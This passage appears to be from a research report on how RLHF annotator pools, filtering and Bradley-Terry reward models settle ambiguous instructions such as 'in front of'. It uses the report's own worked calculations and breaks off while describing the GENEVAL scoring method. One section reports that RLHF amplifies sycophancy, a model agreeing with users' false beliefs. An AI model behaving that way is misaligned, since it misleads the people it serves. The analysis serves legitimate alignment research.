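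Measuring an annotator pool's convention would be safer than inferring it from a country or a language setting. A test of six diagonal scenes, each with a plain object in front of the viewer, would take each annotator a few minutes. Annotators should take it in the language of the prompts they will judge, and preferably in the same form, by reading an instruction and choosing a picture. The auditor should keep each person's results as well as the average, because an average of 60% for the near side could come from a pool in which every annotator switches between sides, or from one in which six out of ten always choose the near side and the other four never do.

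## Tracing how preference data settle on one reading

Testing annotators shows what they mean by "in front of", but not which reading the finished dataset will reward. If six in ten annotators mean the near side, nine in ten training records may favour it, because developers make many decisions between receiving a prompt and training on it. Hardly any of these decisions are about spatial words, so nobody records how they affect the reading of "in front of". The best-documented preference datasets contain text rather than pictures, but an instruction about a ball and a box would go through much the same steps.

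### Writing the prompt and sampling the answers

Developers first decide whose prompts to use. For InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, OpenAI trained the reward model on about 33,000 prompts. Customers wrote 26,584 of them and annotators wrote the rest (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*). A language classifier labelled about 96% of the project's prompts as English, and the true share may be above 99%. Annotators marked 7.9% of the reward model's training prompts as ambiguous. That label helps identify prompts with more than one reading, but it probably misses ones like the ball instruction, because people with a settled convention tend not to notice a second reading.

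*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent public dataset that draws on more languages. Nvidia built its 40,476 comparisons from people's conversations with chatbots. The multilingual part covers 13 languages, led by Chinese at 30%, with Japanese at 7%. It does not include Hausa, Tamil or Tongan. An auditor can compare this list with the surveys of spatial conventions, but the list doesn't show the first language of people who wrote in English.

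Machine translation can change how people read a prompt even when the translation looks correct. Suppose a developer translates a Hausa speaker's prompt for English-speaking annotators. "In front of" would be the obvious translation, but most English readers would then put the ball on the wrong side of the box. The usual check for translation errors, translating the sentence back into Hausa, would probably return the original expression and miss the problem. The only evidence of the change would be the original text, if the developer kept it. A better check is to have Hausa speakers read the original and English speakers read the translation, then compare where each group puts the ball.

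The developer then needs candidate answers. Wang and colleagues produced the two answers to each prompt with two different models from a set of 17. If those models nearly always put the ball on the near side, most pairs will not contain a far-side answer. If each answer independently has a 5% chance of using the far side, only 9.5% of pairs will contain both sides, and in about 90% both answers will use the near side. An annotator who means the far side must then choose between two wrong answers, perhaps by picking the better-drawn ball, and nobody can infer their convention from that choice. Ouyang and colleagues had annotators rank four to nine answers per prompt. With nine answers, the chance that both sides appear rises to 37%. An auditor can check for this problem by labelling the side used in a sample of candidate answers.

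Wang and colleagues also let annotators mark both answers as invalid, which would be natural for a Hausa speaker looking at two near-side balls. However, they removed every comparison that even one annotator had marked this way. The speaker's objection would therefore lead to the comparison being deleted instead of corrected, so an auditor should ask to see the deleted comparisons.

### Guidelines and annotators

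Written guidelines sometimes settle a reading openly. For InstructGPT's final evaluations, OpenAI told annotators that "football" shouldn't mean American football and that "the president" doesn't necessarily mean the US president. The guidelines also favoured asking for clarification when an instruction was too confusing. Because these rules are written down, people who disagree with them can find them. But a guideline writer who hasn't noticed that "in front of" has two readings won't write a rule about it, so annotators will follow their own habits.

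Some developers deliberately leave more to annotators' habits. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf et al., 2025) quotes Anthropic's explanation that, for an early dataset, it largely let crowdworkers "use their own intuitions" about what was helpful or harmful.

Guidelines also affect the reasons annotators give. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), which describes an earlier Nvidia dataset, reports that only 5.9% of annotators' written justifications mentioned stylistic factors such as politeness, and attributes this to its guidance to focus on substance. The annotators may have ignored style or learned not to mention it. Justifications are still worth searching, because a comment such as "the ball is behind the box in answer B" reveals a convention the annotator might be unable to name. Ouyang and colleagues revised their instructions during the project, so an auditor should also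 check whether near-side choices became more or less common when the guidelines changed.

The choice of annotators can favor one reading before labeling begins. OpenAI selected annotators partly for how well their rankings agreed with its researchers', with a soft cutoff of 75%. If researchers who use reflection put many spatial questions in such a test, they will screen out people who use translation, though one or two questions would make little difference. Developers could look for this effect in the rejected candidates' answers, which they would need to keep.

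The laboratories' own papers describe some of the people who do this work. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) surveyed OpenAI's annotators for an earlier project and found a range of nationalities, but more White and American people than others. In the 2022 survey for InstructGPT, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, but only 19 people responded. HelpSteer3-Preference used more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions. In its general English part, 57% of annotators were in the United States, 17% in Britain and 11% in Canada. Its multilingual part drew 13% of its annotators from China and 4% from Japan.

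Figures like these can seem more reliable than they are. Lodoen and Orchard (2025), in *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe half of OpenAI's annotators as Filipino or Bangladeshi, a claim that may well come from those 19 responses. They also point out that a chatbot's users cannot know who its annotators were.

Much of what an auditor needs is undisclosed. The published figures mostly give annotators' nationality or location rather than their first language, and none of the papers reports which frame of reference annotators use. Papers from 2020 to 2025 also don't show who annotates for today's leading models. Location is a poor substitute for testing which frame annotators use, because the Americans in Beller and colleagues' survey were so divided on this.

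### What affects the choice itself

Annotators judge many comparisons in a row, and what they have just seen or read can change which frame of reference they use. Coventry, Andonova and colleagues (2018), in *Cued by What We See and Hear*, showed German speakers a picture of a marble beside a ladybird, the reference object. The experimenter pretended to be unsure which way round the picture went and turned either the ladybird alone or the whole card, then did the same with each later picture. Participants then described where one object was in relation to another. On the first picture they described, 86% of those who had seen only the reference object turn used an intrinsic frame, based on that object's own front and back, compared with 31% of those who had seen the whole card turn.

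A single sentence had a similar effect when nothing turned. After hearing that the marble was "in front of" the ladybird, 83% of participants used an intrinsic frame, compared with 25% after hearing that it was "to the right of" the ladybird. In a second experiment, with English speakers, the influence of an intrinsic example lasted for all six pictures that followed.

When participants saw no turning and heard no example, 53% used an intrinsic frame. That figure is a weak baseline for the turning conditions, because the researchers tested the groups that saw no turning at a university and the others at a science museum. The study suggests that one example about a car in the guidelines could influence later judgements about other objects with fronts. It doesn't show that an example can switch someone from reflection to translation, because it compared intrinsic with relative frames. Developers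 can look for this influence by randomising and recording the order of comparisons and checking whether choices depend on what came before.

A frame may even affect which picture an annotator likes. Bender, Teige-Mocigemba and colleagues (2020), in *Being In Front Is Good—But Where Is In Front?*, tested this with an implicit association test, which infers what people associate with each other from how quickly they sort things. Participants used the same two keys to sort words as positive or negative and to sort pictures by whether a target object was "in front of" or "behind" another. In the first study, they were faster when "in front of" shared a key with "positive" than with "negative", by an average of 231 milliseconds for German speakers, 146 for Chinese speakers and 167 for Japanese speakers.

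Most participants regarded the nearer object as the one in front. Nine of the 37 Chinese speakers regarded the farther object as in front, and they had the positive association with that object instead. A second study found the same reversal among the 15 of 48 Chinese speakers who used translation. People with different conventions can therefore have opposite associations with the same object in the same place.

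If this carries over to annotation, conventions could affect even prompts without spatial words. Suppose a user asks for an appealing picture of a new phone beside an old one. Annotators might prefer the picture in which the new phone is "in front" but disagree about which picture that is. A search for spatial words would miss this prompt. The evidence for such an effect is indirect, because the participants pressed keys under labels that included "in front of" and did not choose between pictures. Only 25 participants across both studies used translation. A direct test would swap the two phones and ask annotators with known conventions which picture they prefer.

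The rating form limits what annotators can report. HelpSteer3-Preference offered six grades, from one answer being "much better" to the other being "much better", with no tie. OpenAI encouraged ties between answers of similar quality. Neither approach lets annotators say "it depends". A tie means that the two answers are equally good, whereas an annotator who notices both readings of the ball instruction may think that each answer is right for some users and wrong for others. With no way to say so, they may choose "slightly better", so a cluster of slight preferences on one type of prompt is worth investigating. The simplest check is to have a sample rated again with an extra option, "depends on what the user means".

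### How filtering hides a divided pool

Processing may remove any disagreement that remains. Wang and colleagues collected three to five votes on each comparison and kept the three that agreed most. If those three differed by more than two points, they discarded the comparison. Otherwise, they averaged the three votes and rounded to the nearest whole number. They kept comparisons that rounded to zero in the public dataset but did not train reward models on them.

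The table applies these rules to invented votes on the ball. Negative votes favour the near side and positive votes favour the far side. The difference is the highest vote minus the lowest.

| Votes | Votes kept | Result |
|---|---|---|
| −2, −2, −2 | −2, −2, −2 | Near side better, used for training |
| −2, −2, +2 | None, because the gap is 4 | Comparison discarded |
| −1, −1, +1 | −1, −1, +1 | Average of −0.33, rounded to zero and not used for training |
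| −2, −2, −2, +2, +2 | −2, −2, −2 | Near side better, used for training |

The first and last rows produce the same training record, although two of the five annotators in the last row preferred the far side. If everyone votes at strength 2 or 3, no dissenting vote can remain in the training data. Wang and colleagues discard large disagreements because they suggest that a task was too subjective or that annotators missed something important. That makes sense for a factual question that some annotators failed to look up, but not for an instruction with two legitimate readings.

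Filtering also makes annotators appear to agree more than they did. Wang and colleagues report a weighted kappa of 0.89, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) calculated 0.39 for HelpSteer2, another Nvidia dataset, after restoring the comparisons left out of the public version. Wang and colleagues attribute their high figure partly to filtering, but the two datasets also used different annotators and tasks, so filtering does not explain the whole difference. An auditor should ask for the raw votes and recalculate agreement from them.

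The company that supplies the annotators may also affect which disagreements remain in the data. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators judged the English and coding prompts and mostly gave votes around strength 2. Translated's annotators judged the other languages and gave more slight preferences. Wang and colleagues suggest that Scale AI may have trained people to judge more firmly, or that the multilingual prompts were easier. Under the rules above, two slight votes for one response and one slight vote for the other round to zero. Disagreement may therefore be lost this way most often in the multilingual data, where differences in convention are especially likely.

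Majority voting has a similar effect without discarding anything. If 24% of annotators mean the far side, which is roughly the share among Americans with a clear preference, the far side wins about 15% of majority votes with three random annotators and 9% with five.

Many datasets omit the annotators' identities, so later analysis can't distinguish annotators who each waver between readings from two groups that each hold firmly to one. Keeping an anonymous code for each annotator would solve this, because a firm group would show up as the same codes consistently choosing the far side.

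### Why annotators disagree

Zhang and colleagues obtained the individual votes for two datasets whose creators had published only combined results. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 comparisons. Three to five annotators, all in the United States, scored the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, and Zhang and colleagues counted the higher-scoring answer as preferred. MultiPref has about 10,000 comparisons with four votes each, from 189 fluent English speakers.

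Zhang and colleagues call a comparison "diverging" if annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of comparisons in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2 diverged. The team read samples of these comparisons and sorted the reasons for disagreement into ten categories. The table shows the percentage of diverging comparisons in each category. The columns add up to more than 100 because one comparison can have several reasons.

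| Class | Reason for disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Underspecified task | 20 | 22 |
| Style | Length | 38 | 44 |
| Style | Format | 20 | 32 |
| Style | Aesthetic taste | 14 | 22 |
| Style | Complexity | 10 | 10 |
| Refusals | Safety | 16 | 0 |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4 | 4 |
| Refusals | Complying or refusing | 5 | 4 |
| Refusals | One kind of refusal or another | 20 | 0 |
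| Errors | Mistakes and made-up facts | 14 | 24 |

One underspecified prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL database server. The two answers both follow this instruction, but under different readings. In one, the model introduces itself as a robust and scalable server, and in the other it displays the server's command prompt and waits.

When the shares are multiplied together, underspecified tasks account for disagreement in about 8% of all MultiPref comparisons and 5% of HelpSteer2's. These figures are a minimum for how often underspecification matters, because they count only the prompts that divided the annotators. If everyone in a pool uses reflection, they will agree on the ball and the prompt will not appear in the table. A more uniform pool therefore leaves less evidence in the data that another reading exists.

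Mistakes in the answers played a part in only 14% of disagreements in one dataset and 24% in the other, which is evidence against treating disagreement as random error. But the categories depend on the researchers' guesses about other people's reasons. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new examples from each dataset, their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of just under 0.6.

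Reward models provide a second piece of evidence. If people disagree only because of random error, divided votes should be most common where two answers have nearly equal scores. Zhang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models and checked whether the score gap was smaller for comparisons that had strongly divided annotators. A divided comparison had a smaller gap than an undivided one only 44% to 49% of the time, slightly below chance. The models matched annotators' choices only about two-thirds of the time, so a more accurate model might show more of a pattern. However, models that output a distribution of scores identified divided comparisons better than chance, which would be hard to explain if the divisions were only random error.

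### Length, style and refusals

The ball example is a good model for the PostgreSQL prompt, because both leave open what the user wants, and the user could settle it with a few more words. It fits length and format fairly well. A request to explain something rarely says how long the answer should be, so annotators fall back on what they are used to. Unlike the side of the box, though, length allows a compromise, as the word "near" does.

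Underspecification explains disagreements about refusals less well. Annotators who disagree about whether a model should help design a video game about overthrowing the US government probably all understand the request, so asking the user to be more specific may not help. The same filtering can hide disagreements about what a request means and about whether to fulfil it, but when annotators are divided over a refusal, the developer has to settle a dispute over values rather than ask for a missing detail.

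Replacing human annotators with a language model does not avoid the problem. The model judge that Zhang and colleagues tested picked a winner in 74% of MultiPref's diverging comparisons and 73% of those where people agreed. In a separate test on underspecified prompts, a model judge gave an average of 8.5 out of 10 to answers that covered several interpretations, but only 6.9 to requests for clarification. Preference data from such a judge could therefore make a robot less likely to ask which side of the box the user means.

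### Whether annotators have stable preferences

Zhang and colleagues show that annotators disagree with each other, but they don't show whether each annotator would give the same answer twice. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that many would not. (RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the training procedure Lambert describes.) They say developers need to find out whether the votes express preferences at all before deciding how to combine the votes.

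An annotator's response can be one of four kinds. In a non-attitude, the annotator has no opinion but answers anyway. In a constructed preference, the annotator forms an opinion on the spot from whatever stands out. A measurement artefact results from a problem with the task, such as a misread answer, and a genuine preference reflects something the annotator values. Survey research supports the concern that some responses may not reflect genuine preferences. People give different answers to the same question months apart, and adding a "don't know" option can change the results dramatically, which is another reason to offer annotators an "it depends" option.

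Ghafouri and colleagues take their first set of evidence from PRISM, a dataset in which people rate chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers found 44 cases in which someone had rated identical content at least 15 points apart, and classified 57% of these as non-attitudes and 32% as constructed preferences.

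The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful prompts are. When two prompts said the same thing in different words, 17% of the pairs of ratings differed by more than 30 points. Less consistent annotators tended to rate prompts as less harmful, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts.

These results are a good reason to ask annotators some questions twice, but they do not show that most votes are meaningless. Ghafouri and colleagues selected the 44 cases because they were inconsistent, so the 57% applies only to inconsistent ratings. In the larger PRISM sample of near-identical items, about 80% of the pairs of ratings differed by less than 15 points. A person can also drift in how they use a 100-point scale while still choosing the same answer of two. The link between inconsistency and lower harm ratings may be partly a ceiling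 effect, because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent.

Ghafouri and colleagues accept that clear differences in quality probably produce stable preferences. In response to the suggestion that annotators were just not paying attention, they note that inconsistencies persisted among those who passed attention checks. They leave open whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

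In the ball example, asking annotators twice would separate those who waver from those with a firm convention, but it would not reveal that two firm groups mean different things. An annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" and one who always reads it as "emotionally supportive" would both pass every consistency check. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and their general remedy for such differences is to improve the question. That works for "helpful", a word in the annotators' instructions that the developer can define, but less well for "in front of", which is in the user's prompt. If the developer rewrites the prompt to say "on the near side", annotators will agree, but the data will no longer show what people mean by the original words.

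### How much is left to annotators' judgement

Buyl and colleagues examine gaps in developers' rules rather than annotators' consistency. They call annotators' freedom to decide which answer is better "discretion", and compare it to the freedom judges have when laws conflict or do not cover a case. To measure it, they had GPT-4o judge which of two answers better followed each of 21 principles, such as being helpful or rejecting cruelty. The result was a consensus if at least one principle favoured an answer and none favoured the other, a conflict if principles favoured different answers, and indifference if none favoured either.

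In the two safety datasets that Buyl and colleagues studied, the principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of comparisons. Even when the principles agreed on an answer, annotators chose the other one 28.9% of the time in Anthropic's harmlessness data and 14% to 20% of the time in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on the question they were answering. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary. Reward models that they trained on the data went against the consensus almost as often as the annotators did.

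"Arbitrary" is probably too strong, because the datasets' creators had not given annotators these 21 principles, and an annotator could go against all of them for a good reason not on the list. The consensus also depends on GPT-4o's judgement, as Buyl and colleagues acknowledge. When GPT-4o was used as the annotator too, its choices went against the consensus less than 1% of the time, which mainly shows that its judgements are consistent with each other. Both datasets are about safety, so the rates may differ for ordinary instructions.

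The ball example shows how this method could mistake a convention for an error. Most of the principles would not bear on which side of the box the ball is on, so the annotator would be free to choose. But to apply "be helpful", GPT-4o would first have to decide what the user meant. If it used reflection, the consensus of the principles would favor the near side, and every Hausa speaker's choice of the far side would count as arbitrary. An auditor who uses this method should check whether the "arbitrary" choices come from the same annotators, since random mistakes would be spread across more of them.

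## Calculating the reward learned from annotators who read an instruction differently

An auditor who knows how many annotators take "in front of" to mean the near side and how many the far side can calculate roughly what a reward model will learn from them. The Bradley–Terry fit combines their choices by a fixed rule better known as a way to count votes in elections.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues define hidden context using a utility u(a, z), a number for how much the person judging an answer values it. The utility depends on the answer a, which the reward model receives, and on the hidden context z, which it does not. In the ball example, a is a picture of the ball on one side of the box and z is the annotator's reading of "in front of". An annotator who reads it as the near side gives the near picture a utility of 1 and the far picture 0, and one who reads it as the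 far side does the reverse.

Each annotator chooses the answer with the higher utility, or tosses a coin if the two are equal. The chance that answer a beats answer b in the data is therefore an average over the pool:

p(a, b) = share of annotators with u(a, z) > u(b, z), plus half the share with u(a, z) = u(b, z)

If 68% of annotators mean the near side, the near side wins 68% of comparisons, and the fit gives the same scores as if each annotator had picked it 68% of the time. The definition also covers ordinary random error, because z can include an annotator's momentary mood or inattention.

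### Why the scores follow the Borda count

The Borda count of an answer is its average chance of beating the other answers to the same prompt. In an election, the equivalent rule gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below them. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers in exactly this order:

r(a) > r(b) if and only if BC(a) > BC(b)

where r is the fitted score and BC the Borda count. The underlying mathematics is much older than reward models. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace its central equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, and note that Bradley and Terry rediscovered it.

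The proof starts from the point where training stops, when no small change to any score would reduce the error further. Write σ(x) for 1 / (1 + e^−x), the predicted chance of winning with a score lead of x. At the stopping point, every answer a satisfies

sum over b of σ(r(a) − r(b)) = sum over b of p(a, b)

The left side adds up the model's predicted chances of answer a beating each other answer, and the right side adds up the actual chances, so the fitted model matches every answer's average win rate. Counting each answer's comparison with itself as a tie adds one half to both sides. The left side is then the same increasing function of the score for every answer, so an answer with a higher average win rate has a higher score.

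The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs of answers drawn uniformly at random, and a score for each answer that can take any value. It also requires the best-fitting scores to be finite. If nobody ever chose the far side, the error would keep falling as the gap between the scores grew. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which doesn't change the ranking rule.

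Real data rarely come from uniformly drawn pairs, and this can change the ranking. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) constructs a case with two equally large groups and three answers, in which each group has a different favourite. Raising the third answer's share of the sampled answers from 2% to 4% changes which favourite ranks higher, even though nobody's preferences change. Collecting more data would not help. The paper shows that the Borda result and this sensitivity to sampling also apply to direct preference optimization.

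The assumption that each score can be chosen freely is also unrealistic, because a reward model calculates all its scores from shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and others that a linear reward model can give the lower score to an answer that every annotator prefers. Such a model can't always fit every comparison, so minimising the total error may mean getting a unanimous one wrong. The calculations below therefore give the scores that best fit the data when each can be set freely, and a trained model's scores may differ.

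### Pooling German and Japanese annotators

The 2017 surveys by Beller and Bender give realistic proportions. If we leave out people with no clear preference and count rotation as "near", 125 of 135 Germans (92.6%) and 42 of 95 Japanese speakers (44.2%) mean the near side. Suppose they use the same readings when they choose between pictures, and each picture shows the ball on one side or the other.

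With only two answers, the fit can match the data exactly. The score gap is the logarithm of the odds:

gap = r(near) − r(far) = ln(p / (1 − p))

where p is the share of comparisons that the near side wins. The gap is 2.53 for a German pool and −0.23 for a Japanese one. In an even mix, the near side wins 68.4% of comparisons, so the gap is 0.77. This is smaller than the average of the two groups' gaps, 1.15, because pooling averages choices and not scores.

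A group's influence depends on its size and on how much its members agree. Suppose 12 German and 88 Japanese annotators each judge the ball once. About 11 of the Germans choose the near side and one chooses the far side. Of the Japanese annotators, about 39 choose the near side and 49 the far side. The Germans' margin of about 10 votes for the near side offsets the equal Japanese margin for the far side, so each side gets 50 votes and the reward model learns equal rewards for both.

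If the German share rises above 12%, the near side wins, even if most of the pool comes from a group that leans towards the far side. An auditor who looked only at nationalities would probably predict the opposite. The 12% figure is imprecise because it relies on a sample of 95 Japanese speakers. The 95% confidence interval for their near-side share runs from about 35% to 54%, so the break-even German share could be anything from zero to about 27%.

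Majority voting before training increases the gap. With three annotators drawn at random from the even mix, the near side wins 76% of the records and the gap rises from 0.77 to 1.17, and with five annotators it reaches 1.48. Halpern and colleagues point out that taking the majority of the whole population leads to a different voting rule, the Copeland rule, which counts how many rivals an answer beats and ignores the margins.

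### What optimisation adds

Training the language model against these scores changes the proportions again. The ideal solution multiplies the odds of the near side by e^(gap/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) uses the same factor for any systematic shift in annotators' choices that the reward model learns, with the caveat that the actual change also depends on the model's capacity and the training procedure.

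The table shows how often the trained model would use the near side if the starting model used each side half the time.

| Annotator pool | Near side wins | Score gap | Near side used, β = 1 | Near side used, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 92.6% | 2.53 | 92.6% | over 99.9% |
| Half German, half Japanese | 68.4% | 0.77 | 68.4% | over 99.9% |
| 20% German, 80% Japanese | 53.9% | 0.16 | 53.9% | 82.6% |
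| 12% German, 88% Japanese | 50.0% | 0.00 | 50% | 50% |
| Japanese | 44.2% | −0.23 | 44.2% | 8.9% |

With β at 1, the trained model preserves the annotators' proportions. With β at 0.1, the odds for the model trained on the even mix rise from about 2 to 1 to about 2,300 to 1, so its behaviour would not reveal that nearly a third of the choices went the other way. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proves that standard training can amplify a majority's preference by several orders of magnitude. It attributes this to the penalty controlling both how close the model stays to its starting point and how varied its answers are. A developer who lowers β to let the model move further from its starting point therefore also makes its answers less varied.

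Matching the annotators' proportions at β = 1 also requires a starting model with no preference of its own, as *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) emphasises. Suppose the starting model uses the near side 90% of the time and the developer trains it on the Japanese pool, which slightly favours the far side. The trained model still uses the near side 88% of the time with β at 1, but 47% at 0.1 and 8% at 0.05. Depending on β, the penalty can thus preserve the starting model's convention or let the annotators' convention replace it, but none of these three values reproduces the 44% of annotators who mean the near side.

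Uneven starting models seem to be common. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of answers from two language models and compared how likely each model was to produce one or the other. The starting models were often far more likely to produce one answer than the other, while the reward models were more evenly divided. Xiao and colleagues suspect that answer length is partly responsible, since any exact sequence of words becomes less probable as it gets longer. The ball example depends on the total probability of all near-side answers, so these results don't show how lopsided a model would be between the two sides.

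Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse amplification when many different answers share a feature. Their subject is sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's false belief, but the mathematics applies to any feature that an answer either has or lacks. If the starting model uses the near side with probability q, training changes that probability by

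q × (1 − q) × (M(near) − M(far)) / M(all)

where M is the average of e^(score/β) over the starting model's near-side answers, its far-side answers or all its answers. Training increases use of the near side exactly when M(near) is larger than M(far). The factor q × (1 − q) is close to zero if the starting model already uses one side almost every time.

Comparing the M values is effectively comparing average scores when the penalty is strong, but a few very high-scoring answers can dominate when it is weak. Suppose every near-side picture scores 1, while nine in ten far-side pictures score 0 and the rest, which are beautifully drawn, score 3. The near side has the higher average score, and with β at 2 its use rises from 50% to 55%. With β at 0.5 it falls to 15%, because the model concentrates on the beautiful far-side pictures. The average score gap an auditor measures therefore predicts behaviour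 less reliably under a weak penalty.

Shapira and colleagues tested the prediction with public reward models. For each question containing a user's mistaken suggestion, they collected 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing answers had the higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. They then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where it had scored higher and less common on the others. The difference in average score predicted the direction of change, even though it was measured on another model's answers.

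If the starting model puts the ball on each side half the time and every near-side answer scores higher than every far-side one, picking the highest-scoring of four answers puts the ball on the near side 94% of the time. This is true whether the near-side answers lead by 0.16 or 2.53.

Sycophancy differs from the ball example because agreeing with a false belief is a mistake, so training that amplifies the opposite preference improves the model. Neither side of the box is a mistake in itself, and amplifying a preference for either side makes the model worse for people who mean the other.

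### An answer that asks which side is meant

The robot could also ask, "Do you mean the side nearest us?" Suppose every annotator ranks this answer second, below the side they mean and above the other side. In the even mix of Germans and Japanese speakers, the row's answer beats the column's answer at these rates:

| | Near side | Asking | Far side | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near side | – | 68.4% | 68.4% | 68.4% |
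| Asking | 31.6% | – | 68.4% | 50.0% |
| Far side | 31.6% | 31.6% | – | 31.6% |

Asking averages 50% however the pool divides, because it loses to the near side among one group and to the far side among the other. One of the two sides always averages at least 50%, so asking can at best tie for first place, and only if the pool is evenly split.

Asking which side the user means may still be the best answer. Suppose the intended side has a utility of 1, the wrong side has 0, and asking has 0.8 because it takes the user a few seconds to reply. In the even mix, the average utility is 0.8 for asking, 0.68 for the near side and 0.32 for the far side. With these values, asking is better whenever fewer than 80% of people mean the same side. For German users alone, asking would be worse than choosing the near side, which is right 93% of the time.

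The comparisons don't record that asking is worth 0.8. If it were worth only 0.2, every annotator would still rank it second and make the same choices, but the near side would have the highest average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove more generally that when annotators' choices depend only on which answer they prefer, no method that learns from such comparisons alone can always rank answers by average utility.

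Adding the third answer also changes the scores of the other two. The best-fitting scores are about 0.52 for the near side, 0 for asking and −0.52 for the far side. The gap between the two sides grows from 0.77 to 1.05, although nobody has changed their mind about the ball. The fitted model predicts that the near side beats the far side 74% of the time and beats asking 63% of the time, when both figures should be 68.4%. Only their average is correct, as the proof shows it must be. Shirali and colleagues show that a single Bradley–Terry model cannot generally represent a mixture of groups that each follow one. If the starting model gave all three answers equal probability, then after training with β at 0.1 the robot would ask about once in 200 attempts.

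These results depend on annotators consistently choosing the answer they prefer. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) assumes that people make noisy choices and err more often when two answers have similar utility, so their error rates indicate how strongly they feel. If annotators choose their own side over asking only 73% of the time, but over the wrong side 99% of the time, then under the same utilities asking wins 63% of its comparisons and the near side wins 59%. The reward model therefore favours asking. If the 73% rises to 88%, the near side wins again.

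Gölz and colleagues also calculate that, at that second level of firmness, the best answer's average utility is at most about 25 times the Borda winner's. In the ball example the ratio is only about 1.2, so the worst case is a poor guide to what usually happens. But their limit assumes that the two answers in each comparison are drawn independently. If they are not, there are cases with no limit on the loss.

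Asking could also win if some annotators ranked it first. About 22% would be enough in the even mix, if their second choices split between the sides in the same proportion as everyone else's. Shirali and colleagues describe a similar case in which one group strongly prefers long summaries, another strongly prefers short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. The medium summary has the highest Borda count but the lowest average utility. A middle answer can therefore score too high or too low, depending on whether anyone ranks it first and how much people dislike the alternatives.

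Annotators could have a reason to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of the Borda count that Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the Japanese pool, the far side wins if everyone answers honestly. If the 44% who mean the near side claimed to like asking best, asking would win instead, which they would prefer to the far side. They would need to know a lot about the other annotators to try this, so it seems a smaller worry than honest disagreement.

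### When pooling is harmless

Pooling does no damage if the prompt reveals which reading the annotator has in mind. The context is then no longer hidden, and the reward model can learn different scores for different prompts. Siththaranjan and colleagues encountered this when they tried to study hidden context using a dataset in which annotators had judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness, without labels for the standard used. Reward models learned to distinguish the two from the prompts, because most harmlessness prompts were attempts to provoke bad behaviour. To hide the context, the researchers had to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard.

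A prompt's language can provide a similar clue. If Germans judge German prompts and Japanese speakers judge Japanese ones, a sufficiently flexible reward model can learn a gap of 2.53 for the German prompts and −0.23 for the Japanese ones. Translating all the prompts into English would remove the clue. Even with the clue, knowing the group is not enough when its members disagree, as the Japanese annotators do, 44% to 56%. The prompt then has to make the intended reading clear, perhaps with the words "on the near side" or an earlier exchange that shows what the user means.

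Pooling also leaves the ranking unchanged if all groups prefer the same answers, even if some prefer them more consistently. Most Germans and most Americans mean the near side, so mixing the two groups would change the size of the near side's lead but not its direction. The minority of Americans who mean the far side would still be outvoted, as they would be in an entirely American pool.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that pooling also ranks answers by average utility when people's utilities for each answer vary around that answer's average independently and with the same distribution, as they might if annotators had small, unrelated tastes in drawing style. Conventions violate this condition, because an annotator who gains from the near side loses from the far side. The ranking is still correct if the two sides are the only answers and a wrong placement lowers everyone's utility by the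 same amount, because the side with more votes then also has the higher average utility.

Errors often harm some people more than others. In an example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, a chatbot advises students on college admissions, and most of its users have high incomes. These users would slightly prefer not to read about a grant for low-income students, while the poorer students badly need the information. The reward model learns to favour leaving the grant out. In the ball example, an auditor would need to ask what happens when the robot picks the wrong side, because the votes record only which side people meant.

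## Checking which frame of reference image-generation rewards assume

Some developers of image generators calculate the reward from the picture instead of learning it from people's choices. A program locates the ball and the box in a generated image and gives a high score if their arrangement matches the prompt. Whoever writes the program, rather than a group of annotators, decides what "in front of" means. If the program counts the nearer object as the one "in front", a picture with the ball on the far side of the box fails, however many users mean the far side.

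A written rule should be easier to audit than a learned reward because anyone can read it. But the newest systems combine rules with learned models, and their designers often don't state which frame of reference the systems use.

### How a program scores "left of" and "in front of"

Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt (2023), in *GENEVAL*, introduced a scoring method that many later rewards build on. Its prompts follow a fixed template, as in "a photo of a dog to the left of a car". The program scores a picture in three steps:

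1. An object detector draws a rectangle, or bounding box, around the dog and another around the car.
2. The program finds the centre of each bounding box.
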